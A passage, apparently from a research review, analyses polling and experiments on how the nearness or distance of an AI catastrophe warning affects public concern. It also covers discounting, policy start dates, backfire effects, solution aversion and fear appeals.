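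Reuters and Ipsos have asked one question repeatedly, which makes for a fairer comparison. In September 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since the question was first asked in March. But if the August poll was about as large as September's, a change would have to reach nearly 4 points to be statistically significant. Both polls also came after the July attack, so they don't compare opinion before and after it. The question is also about AI's current impact on society, which respondents could consider negative because of data centres or job losses without expecting a catastrophe.

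Even a large and sudden rise in concern would not show that nearness caused it, because other events could also have raised concern. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September with his warning about extinction, and his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The heads of several AI companies then called for slower development, and 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed that news. Politicians were also arguing about AI and data centres ahead of the November elections.

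The attack itself may have made a catastrophe seem nearer, but it also gave people reason to think one was more likely and to trust AI companies less. Any of these changes could raise concern. A poll measures only their combined effect, so researchers would need to randomly assign people different accounts of the attack to estimate how much each change contributed.

Concern remained high into October. The AP-NORC Center, a polling organisation, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). That opinion could reflect fear for jobs as easily as fear of extinction.

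### Whether the support reaches the right policies

A campaign about present harms may make people angry about AI and still do nothing to prevent catastrophe. Parents who fear chatbots, for example, may be satisfied with an age limit, which wouldn't stop a company from building a system it couldn't control.

The message that persuades the most people to act may therefore not win the most support for limiting AI development. Suppose a message about jobs persuades three times as many people to act as a message about extinction, and everyone persuaded by the extinction message wants a limit. The jobs message then produces more support for the limit only if over a third of the people it persuades want one. Nobody seems to have measured that share. Workers in Golin and Rauh's study responded to bad news by wanting more redistribution, but the videos in Anelli and colleagues' experiment did affect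 support for AI regulation, so the share may vary a good deal with the message.

Trippenbach and colleagues warn that public pressure could "stall at shallow interventions", such as age restrictions on chatbots, which would calm people without giving governments any new ability to oversee AI. They hope campaigners can steer that pressure towards measures that address both kinds of harm. Concern about suicides linked to chatbots might, for example, lead to compulsory safety testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this to environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda, though they say the comparison isn't a prediction.

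Some of the new polling supports this hope. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies and 73% were concerned about human survival, so at least 13% supported the standards without being concerned about survival. Engagious found that participants supported its six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for emergencies, all of which could help prevent a catastrophe.

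Stronger measures have less support. In Politico's poll, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, but only 48% wanted to pause its development. At least 15% therefore saw such a risk but didn't back a pause. Concern about chatbots may persuade even fewer people to back one than concern about extinction does.

In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues more broadly against seeking public attention through popular grievances. When an issue becomes prominent, he says, politicians connect it to whatever they already campaign on. A critic of large corporations will treat AI as an issue of corporate power, and the fate of any policy will then depend on how voters feel about the economy. His example is Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, whose interest in AI safety he thinks has produced an incoherent proposal with almost no chance of passing.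 He would rather leave rules for the most advanced AI to quiet negotiation, because a small error could make them useless or harmful.

Leicht bases his argument on political judgement rather than data, and he accepts that keeping an issue quiet delays the public's say in it. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that quiet negotiation would succeed. They expect industry lobbying to win unless voters care, so a precise policy without public support would never become law.

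The disagreement depends partly on what kind of policy would prevent a catastrophe. Leicht concedes that a loose alliance can be effective at blocking proposals. People with little in common, from artists in Nashville to those who fear extinction, helped defeat proposals to stop American states from regulating AI. Such an alliance might be enough to halt the development of more powerful systems, since a halt would also protect jobs for a while. It might not be enough if preventing catastrophe requires a detailed set of safety tests, because people who joined over layoffs have no particular reason to care whether the tests are any good.

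## When distance helps support for long-term policy

People who worry about AI catastrophe may still oppose a limit on AI development because they would face drawbacks such as slower medical research or more expensive software. Some psychologists think distance can reduce this opposition. Someone considering a law that starts in several years may think more about whether it is right, and may mind the drawbacks less because nobody faces them yet. If so, campaigners might win more support by making a policy seem farther away.

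That is compatible with making the danger seem near. The harm, and the cost and benefit of preventing it, can each be near or far, and there is no reason to expect distance to have the same effect on all three.

### The same policy at different dates

Economists compare costs and benefits at different dates by discounting, which means treating later amounts as worth less:

value today = later amount ÷ (1 + yearly rate)^years

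Suppose a voter discounts future costs and benefits by 10% a year and is considering a policy that costs 100 now and brings a benefit of 150 in ten years. The benefit is worth 150 ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or about 58, to this voter today, so the policy looks like a bad deal. The table shows how the result changes when the dates change.

| Timing | Cost in today's terms | Benefit in today's terms | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
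| Cost now, benefit in 10 years | 100 | 58 | −42 |
| Cost now, benefit in 3 years | 100 | 113 | +13 |
| Cost in 5 years, benefit in 10 years | 62 | 58 | −4 |
| Cost in 5 years, benefit in 15 years | 62 | 36 | −26 |

Bringing the benefit forward to the third year makes the policy worthwhile, and delaying only the cost by five years almost makes it break even. But a later start usually delays the benefit too, as in the last row. At a constant discount rate, postponing a whole policy shrinks its cost and benefit in the same proportion, so it can weaken a person's opposition but can't turn it into support.

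The benefit of preventing a harm arrives when the harm would have happened. If a warning persuades this voter that an AI catastrophe would come in three years instead of ten, the benefit of a limit moves from the first row to the second. An earlier date could therefore raise support for the limit even if it didn't make the voter more worried.

### Policies that start later

Rogers and Bazerman found in *Future lock-in* (2008) that people are more likely to choose what they think they should do if the choice takes effect in the distant future. *Harnessing Our Inner Angels and Demons* (Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman, 2008), a review of research on conflicts between what people want to do and what they think they should do, treats a petrol tax as a typical "should" policy. The tax is meant to make the air cleaner later, but drivers have to pay more as soon as it starts.

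In one experiment, Rogers and Bazerman asked people how strongly they supported a law that would reduce petrol consumption by raising the price. Half read that the law would start as soon as possible, and half read that it would start in a few years. The later start had more support, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*, which doesn't give the size of the difference. Rogers and Bazerman found the same pattern for limits on overfishing that would make fish more expensive and for automatic pension contributions that would reduce take-home pay.

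The four studies had a little over 900 participants combined. If they were about the same size and each compared two groups, each group had roughly 113 people, enough to reliably detect a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. Like the early experiments on abstraction, the studies may exaggerate the effect, so they are better evidence that a later start helps than of how much it helps.

Milkman and colleagues describe a model by the economist David Laibson that can explain why someone would oppose the petrol law if it started now but support it if it started in two years. In this model, people apply an extra discount to everything that isn't immediate. A constant discount rate can't explain the difference, because delaying the law would also delay the cleaner air by two years.

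Suppose a voter halves the value of anything in the future and then discounts it by 2% a year. If the policy from the table starts now, its cost counts as the full 100 and its benefit as 62. If the whole policy starts two years later, the cost counts as 48 and the benefit as 59, so the voter supports it. The halving is close to an estimate that Milkman and colleagues cite, based on retirement wealth, that Americans treat a dollar next year as worth 53 cents today.

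They also review evidence of this pattern in private choices. Ainslie and Haendel offered people a hypothetical choice between $50 immediately and $100 in six months, and most chose the $50. When both payments were delayed by another year, most chose the $100. Customers of an online grocer bought a larger share of virtuous food when they ordered further ahead of delivery.

When the law is about to start in two years, the cost will be immediate and will count as 100, while the benefit will count as 62, so the voter in the example will change sides again and want to repeal it. Rogers told Stanford Social Innovation Review that his finding was about "binding choices", but a law binds people only until legislators change it. AI companies would also have two years to lobby for a further delay.

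Offering a later start can backfire in other ways. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) argue that inviting people to commit now and act later has more mixed effects than Rogers and Bazerman's work suggests. UCLA Anderson Review describes a field experiment with more than 5,000 university employees who weren't paying into their retirement plan. Among employees offered only an immediate start, 7.5% began saving immediately, compared with 5.6% of those who could also choose to start within the next several months.

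The second figure leaves out employees who chose to start later, but the researchers had expected offering the choice to be more effective overall, and it wasn't. Perhaps the option to start later makes people think there is no hurry, an impression that campaigners would especially want to avoid giving about extinction.

### Late benefits and distrust

People seem to prefer costs to come late and benefits to come early. In *Does Timing Matter?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2008) tested the preference for early benefits in a survey experiment with 1,067 Americans. Everyone read about a plan to reform Social Security, the American state pension system. The plan would make small tax increases and pension cuts immediately to avoid much larger ones later. Different versions put the system's financial trouble, and therefore the benefit of the reform, 5, 10 or 40 years away.

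On a scale from 0 to 1, support was 0.10 lower when the benefit was 40 years away than when it was five years away. That drop is about a third of a standard deviation, which is large compared with the effects of most messages about climate change or AI. About half of it came between five and ten years, though the drop over that interval was not statistically significant on its own at the 5% level.

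These dates clearly changed people's expectations, whereas the dates in Menon and Zhang's messages about AI hardly did. The median participant expected trouble in 6 years after reading "5 years", in 10 after reading "10 years" and in 20 after reading "40 years". People apparently found the most distant date the hardest to accept. The dates may have influenced expectations partly because the text repeated the main points in a summary, which stayed on screen while people answered the questions about the reform.

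People might prefer early benefits because they are impatient, or because they doubt that late ones will arrive. If a government saves money for pensions in 2047, any later government could spend it on something else before then. To separate these explanations, Jacobs and Matthews compared people who thought the government wasted a lot of tax money with people who didn't.

Distrustful people's willingness to pay for the reform was 0.18 lower on the 0 to 1 scale when the benefit was 40 years away instead of five. The delay had no detectable effect among more trusting people. Impatience should have reduced willingness to pay in both groups, so the difference suggests that doubt matters more than impatience.

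However, the researchers found this result only after narrowing their analysis. It was clearest for one of three questions about trust and one of three about the reform, among people who had not read an assurance that the plan would work, so it may be due to chance. The researchers also couldn't assign trust at random.

Jacobs and Matthews' published article, *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?* (2012), adds a second round of the survey and reaches a similar conclusion. Much of the preference for early benefits came from doubts that the policy would work and that politicians would keep their commitments, and there was little evidence of impatience. The article also checks whether trusting people had paid less attention to the dates. They spent about as long reading as other people and absorbed the dates about as well.

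The size of the preference for earlier benefits varies between studies. *Immediate rewards or delayed gratification?*, an experiment on policies whose rewards might take several electoral cycles to arrive, found only a slight preference for earlier ones. Sparkman, Lee and Macdonald (2021) found that people prefer environmental policies that benefit society soon, and that support drops sharply when a policy would benefit only people in other countries. That drop is less of a problem for a limit on AI, because preventing extinction would also save the voters who accepted the limit.

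Distrust may be a bigger problem. In *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context* (2017), Jacobs and Matthews argue that support for costly public investments depends on whether institutions make the promised benefits believable. Pensioners can at least check whether the government has cut their pensions. If a limit on AI worked, nobody could point to the catastrophe it had prevented, so voters would have to trust that regulators were enforcing it and that developers abroad weren't ignoring it. Presenting the danger as nearer doesn't address those doubts, though it does imply that a government would have less time to break its promise.

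### Whether nearness changes people's reasons

Distance could also change how people decide without changing how many support a policy. Brügger, Morton and Dessai (2016), in *"Proximising" Climate Change Reconsidered*, derive this idea from construal level theory and cite an experiment by Ledgerwood and colleagues. In that experiment, people with a distant perspective judged a policy by their broader values, while people with a near perspective paid more attention to incidental information such as other people's opinions. If that is right, a near message could make frightened people more supportive and calm people less supportive, without changing average support.

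Brügger and colleagues tested this with two experiments in Britain. In the first, 80 psychology students read about either climate change in the UK or climate change across the world. In the second, 330 people read longer texts that named the UK or the world more than 20 times. Average support for policies to limit climate change was almost the same for both versions, at 3.58 and 3.54 out of 5 in the first experiment and 3.37 and 3.36 in the second.

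The first experiment found some of the predicted differences in people's reasons. Among students who read the global text, each standard deviation of scepticism about climate change went with 0.60 standard deviations less support for policies to adapt to it. Among those who read the UK text, the figure was only 0.16 and not significant, so scepticism seemed to matter less when the problem was presented as local. Students who reported a lot of fear were more supportive of policies to limit climate change if they had read the UK text than if they had read the global one.

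The researchers had only measured fear, so in the second experiment they also varied it by showing participants either a frightening video, with dramatic music and dead cattle, or a calmer one. The frightening video made people more afraid, but its effects on perceived risk, policy support and personal intentions did not depend on which text people had read. When the researchers used self-reported fear instead, they again found the predicted pattern for perceived risk and personal intentions, but not for policy support.

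That is weak support for the theory, because the prediction failed in the test that randomly varied both fear and distance. The correlations with reported fear have other explanations. Seeing a large risk may itself make people more afraid, and Brügger and colleagues suggest that attachment to one's surroundings could produce both fear and a willingness to act. The longer texts also had only a marginal effect on how near climate change felt, and the second experiment didn't retest the results on scepticism. Campaigners therefore can't rely on this work to decide who should get a near message and who a distant one.

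### Principles without abstraction

The experiment in 78 laboratories found that distance hardly makes people think more abstractly, yet the claim that distance brings out people's principles relies on that effect. Rogers and Bazerman suggested that abstract thinking partly explained their results. In the petrol experiment, how abstractly people thought about the law statistically accounted for some of the effect of its start date on support, according to a summary quoted in the blog post *Beware Commitment*. But this was a mediation analysis, so it can't show that abstract thinking caused the support.

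The abstract of *Future lock-in* reports that the effect can also appear when the structure of the choice stays the same. This is harder to explain by delayed costs, because if the cost is not delayed, something about how people think must have changed. The finding favours the explanation based on principles, but it needs to be replicated with a much larger sample before campaigners rely on it.

Even if distance makes people rely more on their principles, those principles may not favor the campaign's policy. A voter who cares most about future generations might become more supportive of a limit on AI, while one who cares most about free enterprise might become more opposed.

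The explanation based on delayed costs doesn't require construal level theory to be true. A driver can picture the petrol pump in full detail and still mind paying extra in two years less than paying extra tomorrow. The evidence for such preferences comes from choices about money and food as well as from surveys about policy.

### A later limit on AI

None of these experiments tested rules on AI, so we don't know whether a later start date would raise support for such rules. Drivers are familiar with the costs of a petrol tax, but many people may not expect a limit on AI to cost them anything, so they would see little benefit in postponing it.

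A later start also leaves people unprotected in the meantime. Suppose an immediate limit has a 40% chance of becoming law, and 10% of the risk it could prevent falls within the next two years. A limit that starts in two years can prevent only the other 90%. To prevent as much risk on average, it needs at least a 44% chance of becoming law (40% ÷ 0.9). That might be a reasonable trade. But if half of the risk falls within the two years, the later limit needs an 80% chance.

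So the case for delaying a policy's start is weakest for campaigners who think catastrophe is close. The delay would also be hard to explain in public, since someone who warns that AI could kill everyone by 2030 can't easily propose a limit that begins in 2031.

A government could avoid some of this conflict by delaying only the cost, as in the third row of the table. It could impose a limit immediately and borrow money to compensate the workers and companies that lose income, leaving taxpayers to repay the debt later. But borrowing can't postpone every harm. If a limit slowed the search for a cancer treatment, it would harm patients from the start.

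## Why near threats are sometimes resisted

People who warn that AI could kill everyone by 2030 are asking others to accept a frightening claim and, usually, a policy with immediate drawbacks. Some readers may react by doubting the warning. Researchers have studied this reaction mostly in the United States, where climate change divides the parties. In a few experiments, a message about climate change made Republicans less supportive of climate policy.

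### No effect and backfire

A message backfires if it leaves a group less concerned than a similar group that didn't receive it. Suppose conservatives who read nothing rate their concern about AI at an average of 4.0 out of 7, those who read a distant warning at 4.3, and those who read a near one at 4.0. The near warning did worse than the distant one, but it didn't backfire, because its readers were as concerned as those who read nothing. It would have backfired if they had averaged 3.7.

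Zhang and colleagues, who ran the hurricane experiment in Texas, cite several earlier studies as evidence that near messages provoke a backlash, but some of those studies found only that the messages failed to persuade some people. In one, visual tasks that made climate change seem close raised perceived risk among liberals and moderates but not among conservatives. The result of another study looks more like a backlash. After a message described the Lyme disease epidemic as current and caused by people, Republicans were less inclined to accept that people had caused it and less willing to protect the environment. But the message combined nearness with blame, and Republicans may have objected only to the blame.

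The clearest case is a study in Vermont, where people with strong "self-enhancement" values, who care most about their own success and comfort, were less willing to act for the environment after reading about a flood in Vermont than after reading about one in Pakistan or reading nothing. Zhang and colleagues expected the same result in Texas, where they hoped for a less liberal sample, but didn't find it. The Texas messages didn't make climate change feel nearer, but the experiment is still a reasonable test of whether a local message puts off people with these values.

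### Agreeing with one's own side

Identity-protective cognition means judging evidence by whether it fits the views of one's own group. This can make sense for the individual. A software engineer's opinion about extinction won't change whether AI causes it, but if her colleagues think such fears are ridiculous, she could lose friends or a promotion by sharing them. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2012), in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy*, describe a conflict between each person's interest in agreeing with people close to them and everyone's interest in using the best science.

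*Yale study concludes public apathy over climate change unrelated to science literacy* (2012) reports that the Americans who knew the most science and reasoned best with numbers were the most culturally divided over climate change, not the most worried about it. If ignorance caused the disagreement, knowledge should have reduced it. The finding is a correlation, and well-informed people may just know better what their side thinks. Still, it gives campaigners little reason to expect that more facts will settle an argument once it has become a test of loyalty. Kahan, who led the study, advised creating conditions in which nobody sees accepting evidence as "akin to betrayal of their cultural group".

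In *Boomerang Effects in Science Communication* (2012), Hart and Nisbet tested whether this resistance depends on who the victims are. They recruited 240 adults in shopping centres in rural upstate New York. A third read a news story about climate change exposing local farmers to diseases such as West Nile virus. Another third read the same story with the same eight photographs, except that the farmers were in Georgia or France. The rest read no story. Everyone then answered three questions about government action on climate change, for a combined score of 3 to 21.

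Neither story changed average support, because Democrats and Republicans reacted differently. The table shows approximate changes in support compared with reading no story. These were calculated from the paper's regression coefficients for people one standard deviation either side of the average on party loyalty.

| Farmers in the story | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Upstate New York | +1.5 | −0.4 |
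| Georgia or France | +1.7 | −1.7 |

The drop of 1.7 points is about 0.4 standard deviations. Hart and Nisbet conclude that the distant story backfired among Republicans and that the local one had no effect on them. Their experiment is therefore evidence that *distance* can provoke resistance, although people sometimes cite it as a warning about climate messages in general. Republicans also identified less with the distant farmers than with the local ones, while Democrats identified with both groups about equally.

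The evidence is thin because each group had only about 80 people. If a third of them were Republicans, a comparison of Republicans alone would have had about 27 people per group, usually enough to detect only differences of about 0.76 standard deviations or more. An effect of 0.4 that reaches significance in a study this small may well be an overestimate.

Haoran Chu and Janet Yang's larger experiment, *Taking climate change here and now* (2018), supports the same conclusion. Among 1,086 Americans, liberals and conservatives differed less in their perceptions of climate change after reading about a familiar example nearby than after reading about an unfamiliar one far away. But people's cultural worldview and environmental values predicted their policy support and behaviour equally well whichever version they read.

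In *Their Economy and Our Health* (2020), Chu and Yang showed 854 Americans an animated video about how climate change affects either the disease babesiosis or the coffee trade, in either the United States or Indonesia. They report that, as they had predicted, the Indonesian setting widened the divide between liberals and conservatives in both perceived risk and policy support. The disease also divided people more than coffee did. All four groups watched a video, so the experiment can't show whether any version backfired. The divide could also narrow either because conservatives become more concerned or because liberals become less concerned, and only the first would help a campaign.

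The kind of nearness may matter too. *How Psychological Distance shapes Americans' Climate Change Preferences* describes an experiment in which 700 Republicans judged disasters that varied in several respects at once. Disasters that harmed people like themselves made their attitudes 2 to 5 percentage points more favourable to climate action. The disaster's distance, timing and likelihood generally made no significant difference. For AI, this suggests that a campaigner speaking to conservatives would gain more from describing harm to churchgoers or soldiers than from giving an early date, though a result about storms may not hold for extinction.

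### How often messages backfire

Tests of many messages at once suggest that backfire is uncommon. *Reply to Loh and Ren* (2025) reports the effects of 17 climate interventions among strongly conservative people. All 17 estimates were positive, from 0.01 to 0.31, and five were statistically significant. The largest was for a task in which participants apparently imagined harm to themselves. The interventions had less effect on people who were highly sceptical about climate change. Estimates for six of the interventions in this group ranged from −0.15 to 0.14, and none was significant. The standard errors were about 0.1, so small backfires among sceptics remain possible, but large ones are unlikely.

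Small studies that examine several groups will also produce some backfires by chance. If a message has no effect on anyone, and researchers test it on liberals, moderates and conservatives with three questions each, they make nine comparisons. At the 5% significance level, each has a 2.5% chance of looking like a significant backfire. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 20%. Journal editors may then find the backfire more interesting than the eight null results.

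Published accounts can conflict about who resisted. Rickard and colleagues tested a message that set the threat nearby but decades ahead. According to Zhang and colleagues, it did best among American conservatives, which would suggest that a later date reduces resistance, but Maiella and colleagues' review attributes the same result to liberals. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the result is not reliable evidence of how either group responds.

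Backfire does happen, though. *When the Shot Backfires* reports two experiments with people who believed that violent video games have no effect on aggression. After reading evidence that the games increase it, those who played them a lot, and so had a hobby to defend, came to believe that the games *reduce* aggression. Whatever their politics, people who use an AI system all day and enjoy it might react similarly to a claim that such systems could kill everyone.

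### Disliking the remedy

People may also resist a warning because they dislike the remedy that usually comes with it. Campbell and Kay (2014) argue in *Solution Aversion* that this dislike leads people to doubt the problem itself. On this account, many Republicans are sceptical about climate change partly because they associate it with taxes and regulation.

Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014) describes an experiment in which Democrats and Republicans read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees during the century, then evaluated a policy. Among Republicans, 22% thought temperatures would rise at least that much when the policy relied on a carbon tax or other regulation, compared with 55% when it relied on the free market, for instance through new green technology. The policy made no difference to Democrats' belief. A Bangor Daily News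 column on the research, *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), gives 17% and 64%, so the exact figures are uncertain, but both pairs show a large gap.

The climate forecast was the same in both versions, so the result is stronger evidence than a correlation between ideology and doubt. But the samples were small, with between 120 and 188 participants per experiment. Even if half of the largest sample were Republicans, only about 47 of them would have read about each policy, and the 95% interval for a 33-point gap would run from roughly 15 to 50 points. It is also unclear from this comparison whether the regulation made Republicans doubt the forecast or the market policy made them accept it.

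Liberals did something similar about crime. Those who favoured gun control played down violent break-ins when the proposed remedy was looser gun laws. According to the column, they worried more about intruders when they heard that gun control would reduce the danger. People may therefore find a problem easier to believe in when they like the proposed remedy.

An experiment with 438 Americans during the COVID-19 pandemic also supported the idea. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the virus when the text emphasised government regulation. Liberals were less likely to support emergency authorisation of vaccines when it emphasised market solutions. The liberals' result concerns a remedy rather than the danger, so it supports the theory less directly. Both studies are small, and a much larger repetition of the original climate experiment would be more convincing than a test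 on another new topic.

An early date for AI catastrophe tends to imply an unwelcome remedy. If catastrophe might come in 2030, a reader may conclude that only an immediate halt to AI development would be fast enough, whereas a date of 2080 leaves governments time for research, safety standards and a treaty. This gives a patient who hopes AI will find a treatment for her illness, or an investor with his pension in technology shares, more reason to reject the early date than the late one. The early date could therefore raise concern by making the danger feel near and lower it by making the remedy more drastic. If a study found no overall effect, these two effects might have cancelled out.

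The same reasoning predicts that people who already resent technology companies will find the early date easier to accept, because they would be glad to see a halt. Some people in the Politico poll saw a risk that AI would destroy humanity but didn't back a pause, so disliking a remedy doesn't always lead people to deny the danger.

A direct test would describe the same catastrophe to everyone but vary its forecast date (2030 or 2080) and the policy proposed in response: a complete halt, compulsory safety tests or no policy. Participants would say how likely they think the catastrophe is and whether they support the policy. If people who read about a halt rated the catastrophe less likely than people who were given no policy, the proposed halt would have caused the doubt. If that difference was larger for 2030 than for 2080, the nearer date would have strengthened the aversion.

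### Fear without anything to do

Fear can lead people to deal with a danger or to stop thinking about it. In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain when each happens. According to the model, people first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor, they ignore it. If it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If they believe both, they try to control the danger. Otherwise, they try to control their fear by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that the messenger is manipulating them.

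The Australian bushfire emails combined a serious threat with easy precautions, whereas a warning of extinction by 2030 describes a far greater threat and gives the reader much less to do about it. One letter to a legislator is unlikely to stop a company from training a dangerous system. An early date may also reduce efficacy while raising the threat, because it leaves less time for a campaign to succeed. A reader who would have joined a twenty-year campaign may think a four-year one is hopeless.

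Belief in a just world may make hopeless messages even harder to accept. Feinberg and Willer reported in 2011 that alarming climate messages reduced scepticism when they included solutions and increased it when they didn't, but only among people who strongly believed that the world is just. Such people may find it unbearable that children will suffer for something they didn't cause and can't prevent. *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, a plan for replications with 6,860 participants, points out that the original studies were too small to settle the matter.

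Research is mixed on whether fear of climate change leads people to act. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues describe, only moderately afraid people were persuaded more by strong arguments for buying green products than by weak ones. In surveys, people who are more anxious about the climate sometimes do more about it, sometimes do about as much as others, and sometimes take less part in collective campaigns. Other researchers found that anxiety was linked to action only among people who felt personally responsible for climate change. Most people don't build AI, so few feel responsible for it in that way, though some who pay for it may.

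Zhang and colleagues ran their second experiment with 414 Texans in April 2024. One group wrote about a time when climate change had made them anxious. Another read about the human causes of climate change and a large wildfire that had burned in Texas two months earlier, then summarised the passage. A control group wrote about their evening routine. Both climate tasks raised anxiety, but writing about a personal experience raised it more.

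The local wildfire message was less effective on people who didn't already care about others and the environment. Among participants who scored low on these "self-transcendence" values, only the writing task clearly raised anxiety. Similarly, among the 159 conservatives, the writing task raised anxiety by 0.46 points, which was statistically significant, while the wildfire message raised it by 0.13 points, which was not. Near information seems to work best on people whose values already incline them to worry, although the difference by values only just reached statistical significance.

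More anxious participants also saw climate change as riskier, supported more climate policies and did slightly more of a dull task that earned money for an environmental charity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that provoking anxiety could be a better strategy than describing local impacts. But the link between anxiety and action is only a correlation, and the measures of anxiety and perceived risk overlap because one risk question was about how concerned people were.

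Anxiety was more strongly linked to perceived risk among conservatives. In the published regression, each extra point of anxiety went with about 1.6 points more perceived risk among very conservative people and 0.3 points more among very liberal people. This is evidence against the idea that fear makes conservatives more resistant. However, very liberal people may already have been near the top of the perceived-risk scale, and conservatives who are anxious about the climate are probably unusual in other ways.

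The wildfire message may also have discouraged people. In a further analysis, it seemed to raise willingness to share a post about reducing emissions by making people anxious, but to lower it in some other way. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reading about the scale of the fire made individual action seem pointless, as the extended parallel process model would predict. They couldn't check this because they didn't measure efficacy after the tasks.

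It would be hard to adapt the task of writing about a frightening experience to AI catastrophe. A parent might remember a chatbot giving a child alarming advice, but that memory would produce anxiety about chatbots rather than about catastrophe.

### Reminders of death

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a more specific reason why people resist warnings of extinction. They draw on terror management theory, according to which people protect themselves from the fear of death by clinging to their cultural beliefs and self-esteem. A message as blunt as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would therefore catch people's attention and then provoke them to dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues add that members of the AI safety community may be unusually able to engage with such messages, which would explain why they overestimate how well the messages work on others.

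In a typical experiment in this tradition, researchers ask some people to think about their own death, then measure how strongly they defend their worldview, for example by how harshly they judge a critic of their country. Many published studies reported that reminders of death made people more defensive. But when Klein and colleagues repeated the test at many sites, with a large total sample, they found no significant effect. The published studies may reflect the same selective reporting as those on distance and abstraction.

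That failure undermines the claim that thinking about death makes people cling to their beliefs, but people may still avoid the subject. Trippenbach and colleagues also cite research on families who avoid discussing death during cancer care, and someone can put down a leaflet about extinction simply because it is unpleasant. If reminders of death made people cling to their beliefs, campaigners' warnings of extinction could backfire. If people merely avoid the subject, the warnings would waste money without making anyone less concerned.

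Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war that affected public opinion despite showing mass death. They explain its effect by noting that viewers knew what had happened to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that many millions had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War. This is plausible, but it implies that familiarity with a threat influences viewers' responses more than depictions of death do.

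### Whether the parties divide over AI

People can resist a threat because of their group identity only if groups disagree about it. In 2015, Democrats and Republicans differed by around 40 percentage points on many questions about climate change, according to RealClimate, a climate science blog. An American reader would almost certainly have known which party held which opinion.

The national polls of September 2026 suggest that some opinions about AI are less partisan. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of respondents supported independent safety standards for AI companies, which leaves little room for a party gap. If Republicans made up 30% of the sample and every Democrat supported the standards, a 40-point gap would mean that Republicans accounted for 12 of the 14 percentage points of non-support. Engagious also found support for its proposed regulations among both conservatives and liberals.

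Concern about extinction could be more partisan than that. If Democrats and Republicans each made up 30% of the sample and independents the rest, the 73% who were concerned about human survival could include 92% of Democrats, 75% of independents and 52% of Republicans. The total isn't enough to tell whether opinion divides this way. A pause has much less support than safety standards do, so the parties could be far apart on it. Agreement on safety standards is therefore a poor guide to how people would react to the more drastic policy that an early date seems to require.

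The American climate results may not apply even to climate change in other countries. Berkebile-Weinberg, Goldwert and colleagues (2024), in *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide*, analysed data from 51,224 people in 60 countries. Liberals' belief in climate change was 0.35 standard deviations higher than conservatives', and their support for climate policy was 0.27 standard deviations higher. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many trees they earned in a tedious planting task.

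If AI has not yet become a test of party loyalty, party identity should cause less resistance to a near warning about AI than to one about climate change, and the warning might affect Republicans and Democrats by similar amounts. Solution aversion and hopelessness don't depend on party in the same way. An independent who relies on AI at work can dislike a halt, and people of any party can feel powerless.

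The protection could disappear quickly if one party adopted a pause as its policy and the other promised to block it. Readers would then infer from "by 2030" which side the writer was on, as they may have done from "global warming". Hart and Nisbet cite an experiment in which "global warming" made Republicans more sceptical than "climate change" did, while Democrats and independents responded the same way to both.

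## Why the effect of one message is small and fades

Most people who read a single warning neither reject it nor change their minds much. Rode and colleagues found that climate messages had an average effect of 0.08 standard deviations in experiments, where people usually answer questions soon after reading. A campaigner's message has to reach people who are busy with something else, and its effect has to last until they vote or write to a legislator.

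### Why one paragraph changes so little

Some campaigners hoped that talking about jobs or health would make climate policy more popular, because these would feel more personally relevant than the climate. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, tested this in two experiments with 1,664 Americans. Participants read a text that justified climate policy by one of four benefits: lower climate risk, a stronger economy, stronger communities or better health.

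The texts about the economy, communities and health did no better than the one about climate risk on support for policies, plans to change personal behaviour or willingness to act as environmental citizens. This was also true among sceptics. If each text had about 416 readers, the experiments could usually detect only differences of about 0.19 standard deviations or more, so one of the texts may have had a small advantage.

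Bernauer and McGrath suggest that participants arrive "pre-treated", because they have heard similar arguments from the news and from friends. Suppose an argument raises concern by 0.20 standard deviations the first time someone hears it and has no effect after that. If 60% of participants already know the argument, the average effect in the experiment is 0.4 × 0.20, or 0.08 standard deviations. An argument that has already persuaded many people can therefore have a small effect in a survey.

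This matters more for AI now than it did a few years ago. Most respondents to a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news about AI executives calling for slower development, so most participants in a survey experiment that quotes those executives today would already have heard the message.

People also hear claims on the other side, and they tend to choose news that fits what they already believe. Bernauer and McGrath add that views on climate policy depend heavily on things no message can change, such as income, ideology and the state of the economy. Similarly, a short message about AI won't change someone's long-held distrust of regulators.

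Inattention weakens the effect further. About 40% of people in the Texas hurricane experiment failed attention checks. If 40% of readers don't take in a message, its average effect falls by 40%.

### Average effects in framing experiments

Political scientists say a message frames an issue when it stresses one aspect over others. A proximity message is a frame if it keeps the facts the same and only draws attention to how near the threat is. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized average effects on attitudes and emotions. By the usual convention, "medium" means about half a standard deviation, or six times the average effect of climate messages.

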